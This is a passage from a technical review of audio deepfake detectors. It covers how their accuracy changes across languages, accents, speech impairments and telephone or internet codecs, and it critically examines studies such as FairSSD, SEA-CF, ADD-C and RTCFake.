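The silence cue in MLAAD is probably the sound of the pauses rather than their length. Averaging the encoder's output over each silence discards most of the information about length but keeps sounds such as hiss, room echo and breath. These are legitimate evidence up to a point, but the genuine speech in all eight languages comes from one collection of audiobooks, M-AILABS. A detector could learn the background sound of M-AILABS recordings and apply it to five new languages without losing accuracy.

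Testing the same detectors on genuine speech from another source, in the same five languages, would distinguish between these possibilities, but the phoneme study has no such test. A forger can add room noise to a synthetic recording, and a phone with noise suppression removes it from a genuine one, so silence seems a poor cue to depend on in either case.

### Keeping the synthesizers apart

MLAAD also uses the same synthesizers for many of its languages, so a detector trained on German and tested on French may simply recognize a familiar synthesizer. Marek, Kawa and Syga (2025) designed their comparison in *Are audio DeepFake detection models polyglots?* to prevent this. They took detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019, which is in English, and fine-tuned them (continued their training) on MLAAD speech from the synthesizers VITS and Griffin-Lim. They tested the detectors on speech from two versions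 of XTTS, then swapped the training and test synthesizers and averaged the results. For Ukrainian, which XTTS does not support, they substituted other synthesizers.

The best of their five detectors combined XLS-R with AASIST. Its EERs were:

| Test language | English benchmark only | Fine-tuned on the test language | Fine-tuned on the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.81% | 1.65% | 3.61% |
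| English | 1.57% | 0.63% | 1.94% |
| Spanish | 2.48% | 1.10% | 2.60% |
| French | 0.38% | 0.11% | 0.47% |
| Italian | 0.31% | 0.22% | 0.66% |
| Polish | 0.36% | 0.19% | 0.17% |
| Russian | 15.74% | 3.59% | 22.62% |
| Ukrainian | 0.60% | 0.42% | 0.03% |

A detector trained only on English did better on Ukrainian, French, Italian and Polish than on English. Marek and colleagues suspect that the Ukrainian synthetic speech was poor, since automatic transcripts of it differed much more from the intended text than in any other language. They don't explain the results for French, Italian and Polish. Fine-tuning on a little speech in the test language helped in every language, while fine-tuning on the seven other languages made six of the eight results worse. They advise collecting a small sample in the language of interest before a large one in other languages.

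Russian is the hard case. The first Russian figure is an average with a spread of 8.91 points. Repeated tests on 90% of the data would be unlikely to produce a spread that large, so most of it must come from swapping the synthesizers. Russian speech from one pair of synthesizers was evidently much harder to detect than speech from the other pair.

Moreno, Lima and colleagues (2025) controlled the synthesizer more directly in *Revealing Cross-Lingual Bias in Synthetic Speech Detection under Controlled Conditions*. They trained a detector on English alone and tested it on synthetic speech in ten languages, all generated by one text-to-speech system with the same settings. Detection performance still differed significantly between languages, and they concluded that language itself is a hidden source of bias. However, a multilingual synthesizer may have learned each language from recordings of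 different quality, as with the Parler-TTS clips in LRLspoof.

### Neural codecs and South-East Asian languages

The largest drop in detector performance on a new set of languages occurs on SEA-CF, the benchmark that Phukan and colleagues built for the six languages of SEA-Spoof. They compressed genuine recordings with neural codecs, reconstructed them and labelled the results as synthetic. Each synthetic recording therefore has a genuine counterpart with the same speaker, words and microphone, which is close to the matching that Borodin and colleagues recommend. The two differ only in the traces left by the codec, so SEA-CF does not test whether detectors notice a synthesizer's odd accent or rhythm.

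AASIST, a detector trained on an earlier collection of codec speech in English and Chinese, had an equal error rate (EER) of 6.76% on that collection's test set and 28.13% on SEA-CF, which covers six South-East Asian languages. Phukan and colleagues attribute the increase to the sounds, tones and rhythms of South-East Asian speech. They report only a combined EER for the six languages, so readers can't tell whether the tonal ones (Thai and Vietnamese) were harder. Chinese is also tonal, so AASIST had already been trained on a tonal language.

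Training on both collections lowered the EER on SEA-CF to 15.74%. Adding the new languages to the training data, along with their microphones and additional codecs, therefore removed 12 of the about 21 points by which the EER had risen. Missing languages cannot explain the other 9. Harder recordings are a likelier cause, because part of SEA-CF's genuine speech comes from volunteers and YouTube, whereas the English half of the older collection comes from the studio corpus VCTK.

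A larger detector did much better with the same training data. GARUDA, a small audio language model that Phukan and colleagues designed for the task, had an error rate of 2.78%, and 3.17% on codecs absent from its training. They also tested five existing audio language models without further training, and these classified only 4% to 8% of the recordings correctly. The five models probably called nearly everything real, because SEA-CF has roughly ten codec versions of each genuine recording in this test, so a model that always answered "real" would be correct about 9% of the time.

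### From Mandarin to English

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, found a far smaller loss. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source systems and trained a detector, XLS-R with AASIST, on 30 of the speakers. Its EER was 0.83% on ten other speakers. Without retraining, it had an EER of 3.48% on the English ASVspoof 2021 test set of recordings sent over telephone and internet lines, and 4.59% on the other English ASVspoof 2021 test set. Tak and colleagues' plain XLS-R detector, trained on English, had an EER of 6.15% on the telephone and internet recordings.

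Noise raised the error rate more than the change of language did. When Hong and colleagues added noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB (speech ten times as powerful as the noise), the equal error rate (EER) on Mandarin rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. Training the detector with RawBoost, which adds simulated noise and distortion to the training recordings, lowered the EER to 2.55% at 10 dB and to 0.53% on clean speech. The gain may be smaller for noises unlike those that RawBoost simulates. A tester who compares a clean corpus in one language with a noisy corpus in another could easily mistake the effect of noise for an effect of language.

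### Why the losses differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the encoder. AASIST had no self-supervised encoder when its EER quadrupled on SEA-CF, while Hong and colleagues used XLS-R. *SpeechFake* (2025) compared the two designs by training both on English and Chinese and testing them in 46 languages, using synthesizers that both had trained on. After 50 passes through the training data, plain AASIST still did much worse in the new languages, while AASIST with XLS-R did well in most of them. In Spanish, Marek and colleagues got an EER of 24.67% from AASIST with hand-designed spectral features and 2.48% with XLS-R. In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026), Cui, Zhu and colleagues trained a detector on English and Chinese using the encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition model. Its EERs in Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Korean were between 3.91% and 5.65%.

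It is unclear whether XLS-R helps because its own training covered the test languages. The difficulty with Russian fits this explanation, since XLS-R was trained on only 166 hours of Russian, compared with more than 20,000 for English or Polish. But it was trained on even less Ukrainian, 72 hours, and Ukrainian was easy, perhaps because the synthesis was poor.

In *Is Broader Better?*, Hurt and O'Donnell (2026) make a more controlled comparison, using four encoders of equal size with classifiers trained on ASVspoof 2019. On In-the-Wild, the EER was 46.8% for an encoder trained on English alone, 39.0% for 53 languages, 18.3% for 128 (XLS-R) and 22.7% for 1,406. All the test speech was English, so the advantage of the broader encoders must come from something besides familiarity with the test language. The encoders trained on more languages were also trained on more hours of audio, and the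 comparison can't separate the two effects.

Distance between languages explains less. Mandarin and English are unrelated and sound very different, yet the EER rose by less than four points. Ukrainian is closely related to Russian, but the EER on Russian was higher after fine-tuning on Ukrainian (18.08%) than without it (15.74%). Kim and colleagues' correlation holds within SEA-Spoof, but these cases suggest that other differences can easily outweigh it.

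The synthesizers probably matter most. When they are the same in training and test, as in *SpeechFake*, a detector can rely on traces it learned in training. When they change along with the sources of the recordings, as in *XMAD-Bench* (2025), which covers seven languages, detectors generalize poorly. Hong and colleagues' detector was not trained on any of the synthesizers in ASVspoof 2021, but those date from 2020 or earlier and may be easy to detect. On speech from eight recent systems, the same detector's EER was 24.84%. That test had only 326 recordings, so the figure is uncertain by roughly seven points either way, but even the low end is several times the loss from Mandarin to English. A low error rate in a new language is therefore weak evidence of a detector's reliability unless the test speech comes from current synthesizers.

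## False alarms by accent in six detectors

A detector's results may also differ between accents of the same language. *FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this for genuine speech. The study sorted recordings of English speakers by gender, age and accent and counted how often six detectors labeled the recordings synthetic.

### Recordings, thresholds and results

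Yadav and colleagues took their genuine speech from Common Voice. The version they used had about 1.78 million validated English clips (2,600 hours), of which about 0.9 million had labels for gender, age and accent. They built 28 test sets from these, ten of them for accent. The accent sets contain only speakers in their twenties, with 8,100 genuine clips for each group of men and 4,900 for each group of women. Every set contains the same synthetic speech, from the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation data, so the sets in a comparison differ only in their genuine recordings.

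All six detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019. Tak and colleagues built the largest, Wav2Vec2-AASIST, by combining XLS-R and AASIST. Its equal error rate (EER) on the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation data was 0.23%, and the highest EER among the six was 11.58%.

Yadav and colleagues chose three thresholds for each detector on that same evaluation data and then kept them fixed. One threshold gives the EER, another a false alarm rate of 8%, and the last a miss rate of 8%. At the EER threshold, three detectors flagged at least 95% of the genuine clips in every accent group, which leaves almost no room for accents to differ. The other three had these false alarm rates:

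| Accent | Wav2Vec2-AASIST, men | Women | PS3DT, men | Women | MFCC-ResNet, men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 27.4% | 21.5% | 71.8% | 42.6% | 87.4% | 86.5% |
| US | 27.1% | 29.3% | 75.1% | 52.5% | 85.5% | 85.8% |
| British | 26.8% | 33.9% | 83.3% | 62.9% | 90.3% | 80.6% |
| Australian | 21.8% | 61.5% | 81.8% | 79.5% | 85.1% | 91.3% |
| South Asian | 55.1% | 73.8% | 77.9% | 67.8% | 90.4% | 89.3% |

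Yadav and colleagues conclude that most of the detectors unfairly target speakers with South Asian and Australian accents. The evidence is strongest for South Asian speakers and Wav2Vec2-AASIST. At all three thresholds, this detector flagged them more often than speakers of the same sex with any other accent. At the threshold with an 8% miss rate, it flagged 6.8% of clips from South Asian men and 27.5% from South Asian women, but at most 4.7% in any other accent group. The paper describes the detectors as most accurate on US accents, yet US speakers don't have the lowest false alarm rate in any column of the table.

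The results for gender and age also depend on the detector. PS3DT flagged 81% of clips from American men in their thirties and 42% of clips from American women of the same age, while Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged slightly more of the women's clips than the men's. The paper reports the most false alarms for teenagers and people in their sixties. But among American women, Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged 36% of clips from teenagers and 17% of clips from those in their sixties, the lowest rate of any age group.

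### Whether accent is the cause

Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged Australian men less often than any other group of men, but it flagged Australian women almost three times as often. Accent alone doesn't explain this difference well, since both groups have Australian accents. A handful of unusual voices or microphones would explain it more easily.

Common Voice volunteers record themselves wherever they are, on their own phones and computers, so microphones, rooms and compression before upload may differ between countries. Such differences can greatly affect false alarm rates. The baseline detector in *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing detectors, misclassified 82% of genuine recordings as synthetic after speech enhancement software had cleaned them. If noise-suppressing headsets are more common among volunteers in one group, its false alarm rate could rise for that reason alone.

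Another weakness is that Yadav and colleagues count clips, not speakers, and one volunteer can contribute many clips. *VietPrism* (Hoang and Le, 2026) reports that an earlier audit found substantial speaker imbalance in the English part of Common Voice. Yadav and colleagues drew each set at random five times and took the small spread in results between draws as a sign that the results depend on demographics. But they had matched the set sizes to the smallest group, so the five draws for that group contain nearly the same clips. For the larger groups, new draws can still include the same prolific speakers.

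Volunteers also choose their own accent labels. "South Asian" can cover someone who grew up speaking English in Delhi and someone who learned it as an adult in Colombo.

A matched study would record many speakers of each accent reading the same sentences in the same room, with the same microphone and file format. It would balance the groups by age and sex, have listeners rate the accents without seeing the labels, and treat each speaker as one observation. Recording everyone again on several ordinary phones would show how much the device matters. Actors and others who can read naturally in two accents would allow an even closer comparison, because the voice would stay the same.

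### Speakers who stutter

To test the effect of speech impairment, Yadav and colleagues used 21,855 clips from SEP-28k, a collection of podcasts with people who stutter. The clips contain drawn-out sounds, repeated syllables and words, and pauses or gasps. At the EER threshold, the six detectors flagged an average of 82% of the clips as synthetic. The average EER was 36.3%, compared with 5.3% for the fluent speakers in ASVspoof 2019. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the detectors are unfair to people who stutter.

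This comparison sets podcasts against studio recordings, however. The fluent volunteers in Common Voice are a better yardstick, though still an imperfect one:

| Detector | False alarm rate, stuttering podcasts | Range over fluent Common Voice groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | 70.0% | 17–74% |
| PS3DT | 52.0% | 42–83% |
| MFCC-ResNet | 87.4% | 72–91% |
| TSSDNet | 88.1% | 92–99% |
| Spec-ResNet | 96.4% | 99–100% |
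| LFCC-GMMs | 97.3% | 100% |

Three detectors had lower false alarm rates for people who stutter than for any fluent group. Only Wav2Vec2-AASIST seems likely to raise more false alarms because of stuttering, since its rate for fluent American speakers was at most 36%. It is also the most accurate of the six on ASVspoof 2019, so the result deserves a follow-up comparing fluent and stuttered passages by the same person in the same podcast.

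### What unequal false alarm rates do

Unequal false alarm rates affect the people a detector wrongly rejects in the same way, whatever the cause. Suppose a bank screens 10,000 calls from Canadian women and 10,000 from South Asian women, and 100 calls in each group are synthetic. It uses Wav2Vec2-AASIST at the threshold with an 8% miss rate, and gets the false alarm rates Yadav and colleagues measured (0.91% for Canadian women and 27.53% for South Asian women). If the miss rate holds for both groups, the detector catches 92 synthetic calls in each. It also rejects about 90 genuine Canadian callers and 2,725 genuine South Asian callers. About half of the alarms for Canadian women are correct, compared with 3% for South Asian women.

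The same callers are likely to set off false alarms again, because they keep their accent and usually their phone. When a witness offers a recording as evidence, an alarm can shift the burden of proof. At these rates, a synthetic recording is about 100 times as likely as a genuine one to set off an alarm if the speaker is in the first group, but only about 3 times as likely if the speaker is in the second. A court that is told only the detector's overall error rate would give an alarm far too much weight against a witness from the second group.

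Setting a separate threshold for each group can reduce the disparity in false alarms. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) cites earlier work in which thresholds set by gender cut it by 54% to 75%. To set thresholds by accent, the operator would have to know the caller's accent, and raising the threshold would let through more clones of those speakers. Separate thresholds would help some groups in FairSSD more than others. Wav2Vec2-AASIST had an EER of only 4.7% for Australian women, so most of their false alarms came from a threshold that did not suit their recordings. For South Asian women the EER was 18.6%, so no threshold would keep both false alarms and missed clones low.

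### Evidence on newer detectors

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the FairSSD accent comparison with current detectors or reported false alarm rates for people speaking a second language. *What You Read Isn't What You Hear* (2025), which examines how a sentence's wording affects detectors, lists false alarms on non-native speakers as untested. Recent fairness research mostly concerns other groups. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) compares men and women, and *DeepFense* (2026) measures fairness by audio quality, gender and language.

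Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, found that UTMOS, a program that rates speech quality, tended to give genuine speakers lower scores when their foreign accent was stronger. UTMOS is not a detector, but a detector could similarly mistake an accent for a flaw in synthesis.

*IndieFake Dataset* (Kumar, Verma and More, 2025) tested five detectors trained on ASVspoof 2021 on English speech from 50 Indian speakers. The detectors' EERs ranged from 24% to 51%. Two of them did even worse on In-the-Wild, which has no Indian speakers, so the results don't isolate an accent effect. None of the detectors used a self-supervised encoder.

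Dialects offer better evidence, though mostly as EERs rather than false alarm rates. Hoang and Le collected genuine Vietnamese speech by 1,262 people from YouTube and cloned the voices with four recent synthesizers. They paired each clone with a genuine clip of the same speaker saying the same words. These are the EERs for four of their five detectors, averaged over the synthesizers:

| Detector | North | South | Central | Southwest | Overseas |
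|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-Arena 1B | 18.3% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 28.7% | 26.9% |
| DF-Arena 500M | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.3% | 33.2% | 28.3% |
| AntiDeepfake XLS-R-2B | 14.4% | 13.7% | 13.1% | 14.4% | 13.4% |
| AntiDeepfake W2V2-L | 32.0% | 31.2% | 33.3% | 35.5% | 14.2% |

The fifth detector was no better than chance in any dialect. Both DF-Arena detectors did clearly worse on Southwestern and overseas speakers, but these groups contain only 30 and 39 people. W2V2-L did best on the overseas group. XLS-R-2B's similar results across dialects are weak evidence about the effect of dialect, because its EER was 56% for one synthesizer and almost zero for the other three. Hoang and Le warn that recording conditions, the mix of speakers and the synthesizers used may explain the differences.

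*ArFake* (2025) took a detector based on the speech recognizer Whisper, trained it on all but one of its Arabic dialects, and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy ranged from 88.5% for Palestinian to 93.5% for Moroccan, a much smaller spread than in FairSSD. A 2026 competition had a track for generalization across Arabic dialects, where the organizers' XLS-R and AASIST baseline had an EER of 14.54%. *UZH-CL at ArA-DF 2026* (Farhadipour, Vukovic and Motlicek, 2026) reached an EER of 1.96% by combining several detectors.

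One of their comparisons suggests that much of the difficulty on the dialect track was acoustic. They trained two detectors with the same encoder on the same Arabic recordings, but added simulated noise, distortion and room echo to the training data for only one. The detector trained with these additions had an EER of 3.01%, compared with 9.34% for the other. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the paper does not break the results down by dialect.

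In *SCDF*, Staněk, Srna and colleagues (2025) took all their genuine speech from one institution, the European Parliament, which makes their results a useful contrast. Five detectors built on XLS-R scored genuine speakers of five languages with no significant differences between languages. With only ten speakers per language, the test could have missed moderate differences, and the dataset has no labels for accent or for native speakers. Still, the results fit the suspicion that recording conditions account for part of the difference FairSSD attributes to accent.

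### Accent as a sign of synthesis

Synthesizers don't reproduce all accents equally well. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. Listeners heard a bigger difference between clone and original for the accented speakers than for the standard speakers. Cloning also made speech easier to understand, especially accented speech. Both results could be explained by the systems weakening the accents, although the two groups came from different collections of recordings.

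In *Synthetic speech detection in Brazilian Portuguese through accent-related features*, Leite, Valadares and Biscainho (2026) use unnatural accents to detect synthetic speech. They argue that text-to-speech systems trained on speakers from all over Brazil produce a "diluted" accent that belongs to no region. For example, some Brazilians pronounce the "d" in "dia" (day) as a plain "d", and others pronounce it like the English "j". People tend to keep to one pronunciation, while a synthesizer may switch between them.

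Their method uses a speech recognition program to find sounds that vary by region: "s" and "r" at the end of a syllable, "d" and "t" before an "i" sound, and certain vowels. It then combines measurements from many clips into one profile per speaker. In a separate analysis of the consonants, they measured switching within an utterance by its entropy:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of cases in which the speaker uses pronunciation *k*. A speaker who pronounces "d" the same way all four times has an entropy of 0. Using one pronunciation three times and another once gives 0.81, and an even split between two gives 1. Synthetic voices switched between pronunciations significantly more than genuine ones for "r" and for "d" and "t", but not for "s".

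The main experiment compared 364 genuine speakers with 57 stock voices from eight text-to-speech providers, and tested on systems left out of training. A classifier with 46 features, mostly the recognizer's scores for the regional consonants, had an equal error rate of 3.3%. Features from XLS-R gave 1.8%. Combining the two sets gave 1.5%, but this improvement was well within the variation between test rounds. Although Leite and colleagues adjusted all recordings to the same loudness and sampling rate, the genuine and synthetic speech came from different sources, so the recognizer's scores may also reflect sound quality.

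The method is much weaker against cloned voices, which matter most in impersonation. On BRSpeech-DF, a collection of Brazilian voice clones, the same 46 features had an EER of 37.3%. Adding them to the best combination of other features only lowered its EER from 2.06% to 2.00%. Leite and colleagues explain that a clone can follow the target speaker's pronunciation, which makes its accent more consistent. The method also needs more speech than a short voice message would provide. Accuracy hardly improved until there were about ten clips per speaker, and the main experiment used 50.

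Genuine speakers with mixed accents are a further problem because the entropy measure would place them closer to the synthetic voices. Someone who grew up in Recife and moved to São Paulo may switch between two pronunciations of "dia" in one conversation, as may a child of parents from different regions or a person who learned Portuguese as an adult. Noise could also move genuine speakers closer to the synthetic voices if it makes the recognizer mishear some sounds. Leite and colleagues chose genuine speakers from many dialects but give no false alarm rates by region or for people with mixed accents. Comparing a disputed recording with the same person's earlier speech would be fairer to such speakers than expecting one consistent accent, if enough earlier recordings exist.

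## Detection over telephone and internet calls

A call alters a voice several times before it reaches a detector. *RTCFake* (Xue, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence for internet calls. The sender's device suppresses noise and echo, a codec compresses the speech, the network loses part of it, and the receiver's device decodes and adjusts what arrives. Any of these steps can remove traces of synthesis or distort genuine speech in ways that a detector mistakes for such traces.

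### A voice on its way through a call

Noise suppression removes background sound, most noticeably in pauses. It can also remove any faint buzz that a synthesizer leaves there, and it makes a genuine speaker's pauses unnaturally clean. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) traced the scores of three detectors to the moments in each recording that influenced them most. The detectors shared the WavLM encoder but had different classifiers. In the detector that used AASIST, unusually clean silence often pushed the score toward synthetic.

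To check this, they replaced most of the encoder's output during the pauses with an average taken from genuine silence. At a fixed threshold, the AASIST version's miss rate rose from 4.06% to 99.99%, although its equal error rate (EER) rose only to 5.08%. The ranking of recordings by score stayed nearly the same, but almost every score moved to the "genuine" side of the threshold. Results for a detector with a different classifier, CA-MHFA, hardly changed, so sensitivity to pauses varies between detectors.

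Calls also limit the frequency range of speech. Narrowband calls use 8,000 samples per second and carry nothing above 4,000 hertz, while wideband calls use 16,000 and reach 8,000 hertz. Converting a narrowband recording to the higher rate makes it fit a detector's input but leaves the upper half of the spectrum empty in both genuine and synthetic speech.

It is uncertain how much of the evidence detectors use is lost when a phone line removes high frequencies. In *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, Li, Chen and Wei (2025) tested ten detectors on filtered recordings and found that high-pass filters, which remove low frequencies, harmed detection more than low-pass filters did. This suggests that many detectors depend more on low frequencies, most of which a phone line keeps, although Li, Chen and Wei infer that many depend on high frequencies.

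A speech codec then divides the sound into short frames. Many call codecs describe each frame by a filter that represents the vocal tract and a signal that drives it. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such codecs smooth away details that don't fit their model of normal speech, including traces of synthesis. The evidence is thin, consisting of scatter plots and small differences in EER, from 0.29% for the codec Opus to 0.63% for EVS.

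The effect on genuine speech is better documented. All three detectors in Staněk and colleagues' study gave high synthetic scores to heavily compressed genuine recordings, in which annotators noted flat energy and "missing depth". The annotators examined only 100 recordings. Ten were genuine, and these were chosen because every detector had confidently misjudged them, so they show that the error occurs but can't be used to estimate how often.

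Internet calls and modern mobile calls send the frames in packets, some of which arrive too late or not at all. The receiver conceals each gap, typically by continuing the sound that came before it. The loss removes any traces of synthesis in the missing audio, and the concealment adds short pieces of machine-generated speech to genuine calls. The receiver may also generate the high frequencies missing from narrowband audio, which adds more artificial sound to a human voice.

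Gain control evens out the volume. Staněk and colleagues tested a similar effect by reducing peaks above −20 decibels and then raising the whole recording by 10 decibels. At fixed thresholds, the three detectors wrongly flagged between 8% and 12% of genuine recordings as synthetic, up from between 4% and 5%. The share of synthetic recordings they missed changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

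### The ADD-C benchmark

Shi, Shi and colleagues built a test set called ADD-C to measure the effects of codecs and packet loss together (*Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios*, 2025). They took 2,000 genuine and 2,000 synthetic English clips from existing datasets, including ASVspoof 2021, and ran each one through software versions of six codecs: AMR-WB, EVS, IVAS, Opus, Speex and SILK. For each codec they simulated packet loss of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, which gave 24,000 clips at each loss rate.

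The baseline detectors were a Gaussian mixture model (a statistical model without a neural network), a small convolutional network called LCNN, and AASIST, all trained on clean audio from the same datasets. The average equal error rate was 5.3 percentage points higher on coded audio without packet loss than on clean audio. Most results worsened further as packet loss increased.

The researchers then made 1.8 million training clips with the same codecs and loss rates. Detectors trained on these clips gave nearly the same results in all conditions, but a detector can have a stable EER and still barely work. In a follow-up paper on the attention framework, the group repeated this training for the three baselines and for three networks proposed in the benchmark paper. The three proposed networks differ in their input, which is the raw waveform, LFCC or CQCC. The last two are compact descriptions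 of the spectrum.

| Detector trained on coded audio | EER, clean | EER, coded without loss | EER, coded with 20% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.33% | 0.26% | 0.77% |
| LCNN | 0.63% | 0.86% | 1.43% |
| Proposed network, LFCC | 1.20% | 1.44% | 2.85% |
| Proposed network, CQCC | 33.35% | 33.58% | 33.64% |
| Proposed network, waveform | 38.65% | 38.61% | 38.74% |
| Gaussian mixture model | 45.15% | 44.99% | 43.98% |

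The three steadiest detectors in the table are also the three worst, because codecs can't make a detector much worse when it is already close to guessing. AASIST's results are more informative. Its EER tripled between no loss and 20% loss but stayed below 1%, so these codecs evidently preserve enough evidence of synthesis for a detector to learn from.

The simulated call conditions were fairly mild. Every codec ran in wideband at about 24 kilobits per second, almost twice the rate of the older GSM mobile codec, and none of the clips went through noise suppression or a narrowband phone line. The detectors had not seen the test clips before, but they had seen other clips from the same synthesizers and source datasets. AASIST's error rates are therefore weak evidence of how well it would perform on a call from a stranger using an unfamiliar synthesizer.

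### Codecs missing from the training data

The same objection applies to the codecs, since the detectors had trained on all six. Shi and colleagues' follow-up tested this by leaving some codecs out of the training of its new network, again with different descriptions of the spectrum as input (MFCC is a third kind):

| Codecs in training | Codecs in test | EER, LFCC | EER, CQCC | EER, MFCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
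| All six | All six, and clean audio | 0.22% | 0.67% | 0.15% |
| AMR-WB, Opus, SILK, IVAS | EVS, Speex | 2.59% | 3.46% | 2.83% |
| AMR-WB, Opus, SILK | IVAS, EVS, Speex | 4.18% | 10.34% | 2.37% |

The bottom row also has heavier packet loss in the test (10% and 20%) than in training (at most 5%). This row is the better test of transfer because IVAS extends EVS, so a detector trained on IVAS has already been trained on something close to EVS. But with MFCC, the harder test produced the lower error rate, which suggests that differences of half a point mean little here.

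Leaving codecs out of training multiplied error rates by 5 to 19, from a very low base. Training on coded audio thus helps with new codecs to some degree, at least when the synthesizers and source datasets stay the same. However, *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) found that transmission and editing often made detectors perform worse even though they had been trained on similar effects, and it calls robustness to these effects an unsolved issue.

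### The seven transmission conditions of ASVspoof 2021

*ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organizers sent genuine and synthetic speech over real internet and telephone connections. Some internet transmissions stayed within a local network, and others went from France to Italy or Singapore. For one condition, the organizers called from a mobile phone in Spain over the public telephone network, where they could neither control nor identify the codecs. Another condition has no transmission. Every condition has the same balance of speakers and synthesizers, so differences between conditions reflect the transmission.

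Competitors could train only on the clean speech of ASVspoof 2019, but they were allowed to compress it with software. Liu and colleagues conclude that the entries were robust to coding and transmission. Tak and colleagues' best XLS-R detector had an EER below 1% in all seven conditions, which supports this conclusion for synthesizers of that period.

Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, asked which measurements of a voice remain useful on these lines without any coded training data. They computed 36 features per recording. Eight describe formants, the resonances of the vocal tract, 21 describe the spectrum in the form of cepstral coefficients, and seven describe prosody, such as pitch and loudness. They ranked the features on clean speech by how well each separates the two classes:

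$$r=P(\text{genuine}>\text{synthetic})-P(\text{genuine}<\text{synthetic})$$

Here the two probabilities are that a feature's value is higher, or lower, in a random genuine recording than in a random synthetic one. An *r* of 0 means no separation, and 1 or −1 means complete separation. Of the 36 features, 33 differed significantly between the classes, but with 25,380 recordings even small differences can be significant. Only four features had an *r* above 0.5 or below −0.5, and all four concern the first formant, the lowest resonance: its average frequency, its bandwidth, its variability and its ratio to the second formant. The average frequency was 666 hertz in genuine speech and 553 in synthetic speech, with an *r* of 0.71, so the genuine recording has the higher value in about 85% of pairs.

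No cepstral or prosodic feature passed the selection. Because the selection used clean speech, this shows only that none of these features separates real from synthetic speech well on its own, not that a phone line destroys them. The evidence about calls comes from the next step, in which Sukhdeve and colleagues compared three detectors trained only on clean speech: a classifier using the four formant features, another using all 36 features, and AASIST.

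| Transmission | Sampling rate | AASIST | All 36 features | Four formant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 kHz | 23.7% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| Internet, G.722 codec | 16 kHz | 26.0% | 18.2% | 22.4% |
| Internet, Opus | 16 kHz | 36.8% | 20.8% | 21.8% |
| Internet, A-law | 8 kHz | 23.9% | 25.0% | 23.1% |
| Internet, μ-law | 8 kHz | 24.5% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| Internet, GSM | 8 kHz | 35.8% | 24.1% | 22.3% |
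| Mobile phone and telephone network | 8 kHz | 46.7% | 31.1% | 21.6% |

Across the conditions, the EER varies by 3.4 points with the four formant features, 13.1 with all 36 features and 23.0 with AASIST. The 36 features beat the four formant features at 16 kHz but do worse on every 8 kHz line. A-law halves the sampling rate but stores each sample simply, at 64 kilobits per second, and it barely changed AASIST's EER. Opus at 16 kilobits per second and GSM at 13 raised it by more than 12 points, so heavy compression seems to have hurt AASIST more than the narrow band did.

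However, AASIST's result without transmission is suspicious. Sukhdeve and colleagues attribute the increase from 1.73% on ASVspoof 2019 to 23.7% in this test to unfamiliar synthesizers. But the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set contained the same 13 synthesizers, and Liu and colleagues describe the untransmitted condition as identical to the 2019 scenario. Part of the increase may come from 16,926 extra recordings in the test, apparently a subset with trimmed silences, but they could account for only about half of it even if AASIST had misjudged every one.

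AASIST's EER over all seven conditions was 30.7% in this study, compared with 11.47% in Tak and colleagues' best run, so a problem in training or testing probably made AASIST look worse than it is. The comparison between the two sets of hand-designed features doesn't depend on AASIST's result.

Sukhdeve and colleagues present the formant features as an aid to explanation and advise against using them as a detector. At an EER of 22.9% over all seven conditions, the classifier would flag more than one in five genuine callers. The four features are also largely redundant, since a single underlying dimension accounts for 79% of their variation. One voice conversion system in the training data left the average first formant at 660 hertz, almost the same as in genuine speech, and newer synthesizers may imitate the resonances even better.

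Formants have the advantage that an examiner can inspect them. If a neural detector flags a recording, the examiner can check whether the first formant is unusually low or steady and explain this to a court. If the formants are normal despite a high synthetic score, the score might reflect a codec artefact instead. Sukhdeve and colleagues recommend less confidence for narrowband calls, because reducing the sampling rate alone shifts the measurements. They also caution that the steadiness may come from the software that estimates formants rather than from the formants themselves.

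Training on coded speech reduced the 36-feature classifier's variation to about 2 points but did not help the four-feature classifier. As in ADD-C, the training codecs overlapped with those in the test.

### Calls through current apps and phones

RTCFake tests a stronger detector, XLS-R with AASIST, on calls through seven apps. Xue and colleagues generated English and Chinese speech with ten recent synthesizers, fed it and genuine recordings into the apps on one computer, and recorded the output on another. They trained the detector in three ways, with transmitted training speech from Zoom and QQ only:

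| Test audio | EER, trained before transmission | EER, trained after transmission | EER, trained on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not transmitted | 5.42% | 9.57% | 4.84% |
| Zoom | 6.79% | 5.05% | 3.79% |
| QQ | 20.40% | 7.30% | 6.24% |
| WeChat | 13.10% | 8.05% | 7.03% |
| DingTalk | 12.56% | 8.79% | 6.76% |
| Lark | 16.72% | 10.53% | 8.51% |
| VooV | 16.07% | 11.77% | 10.17% |
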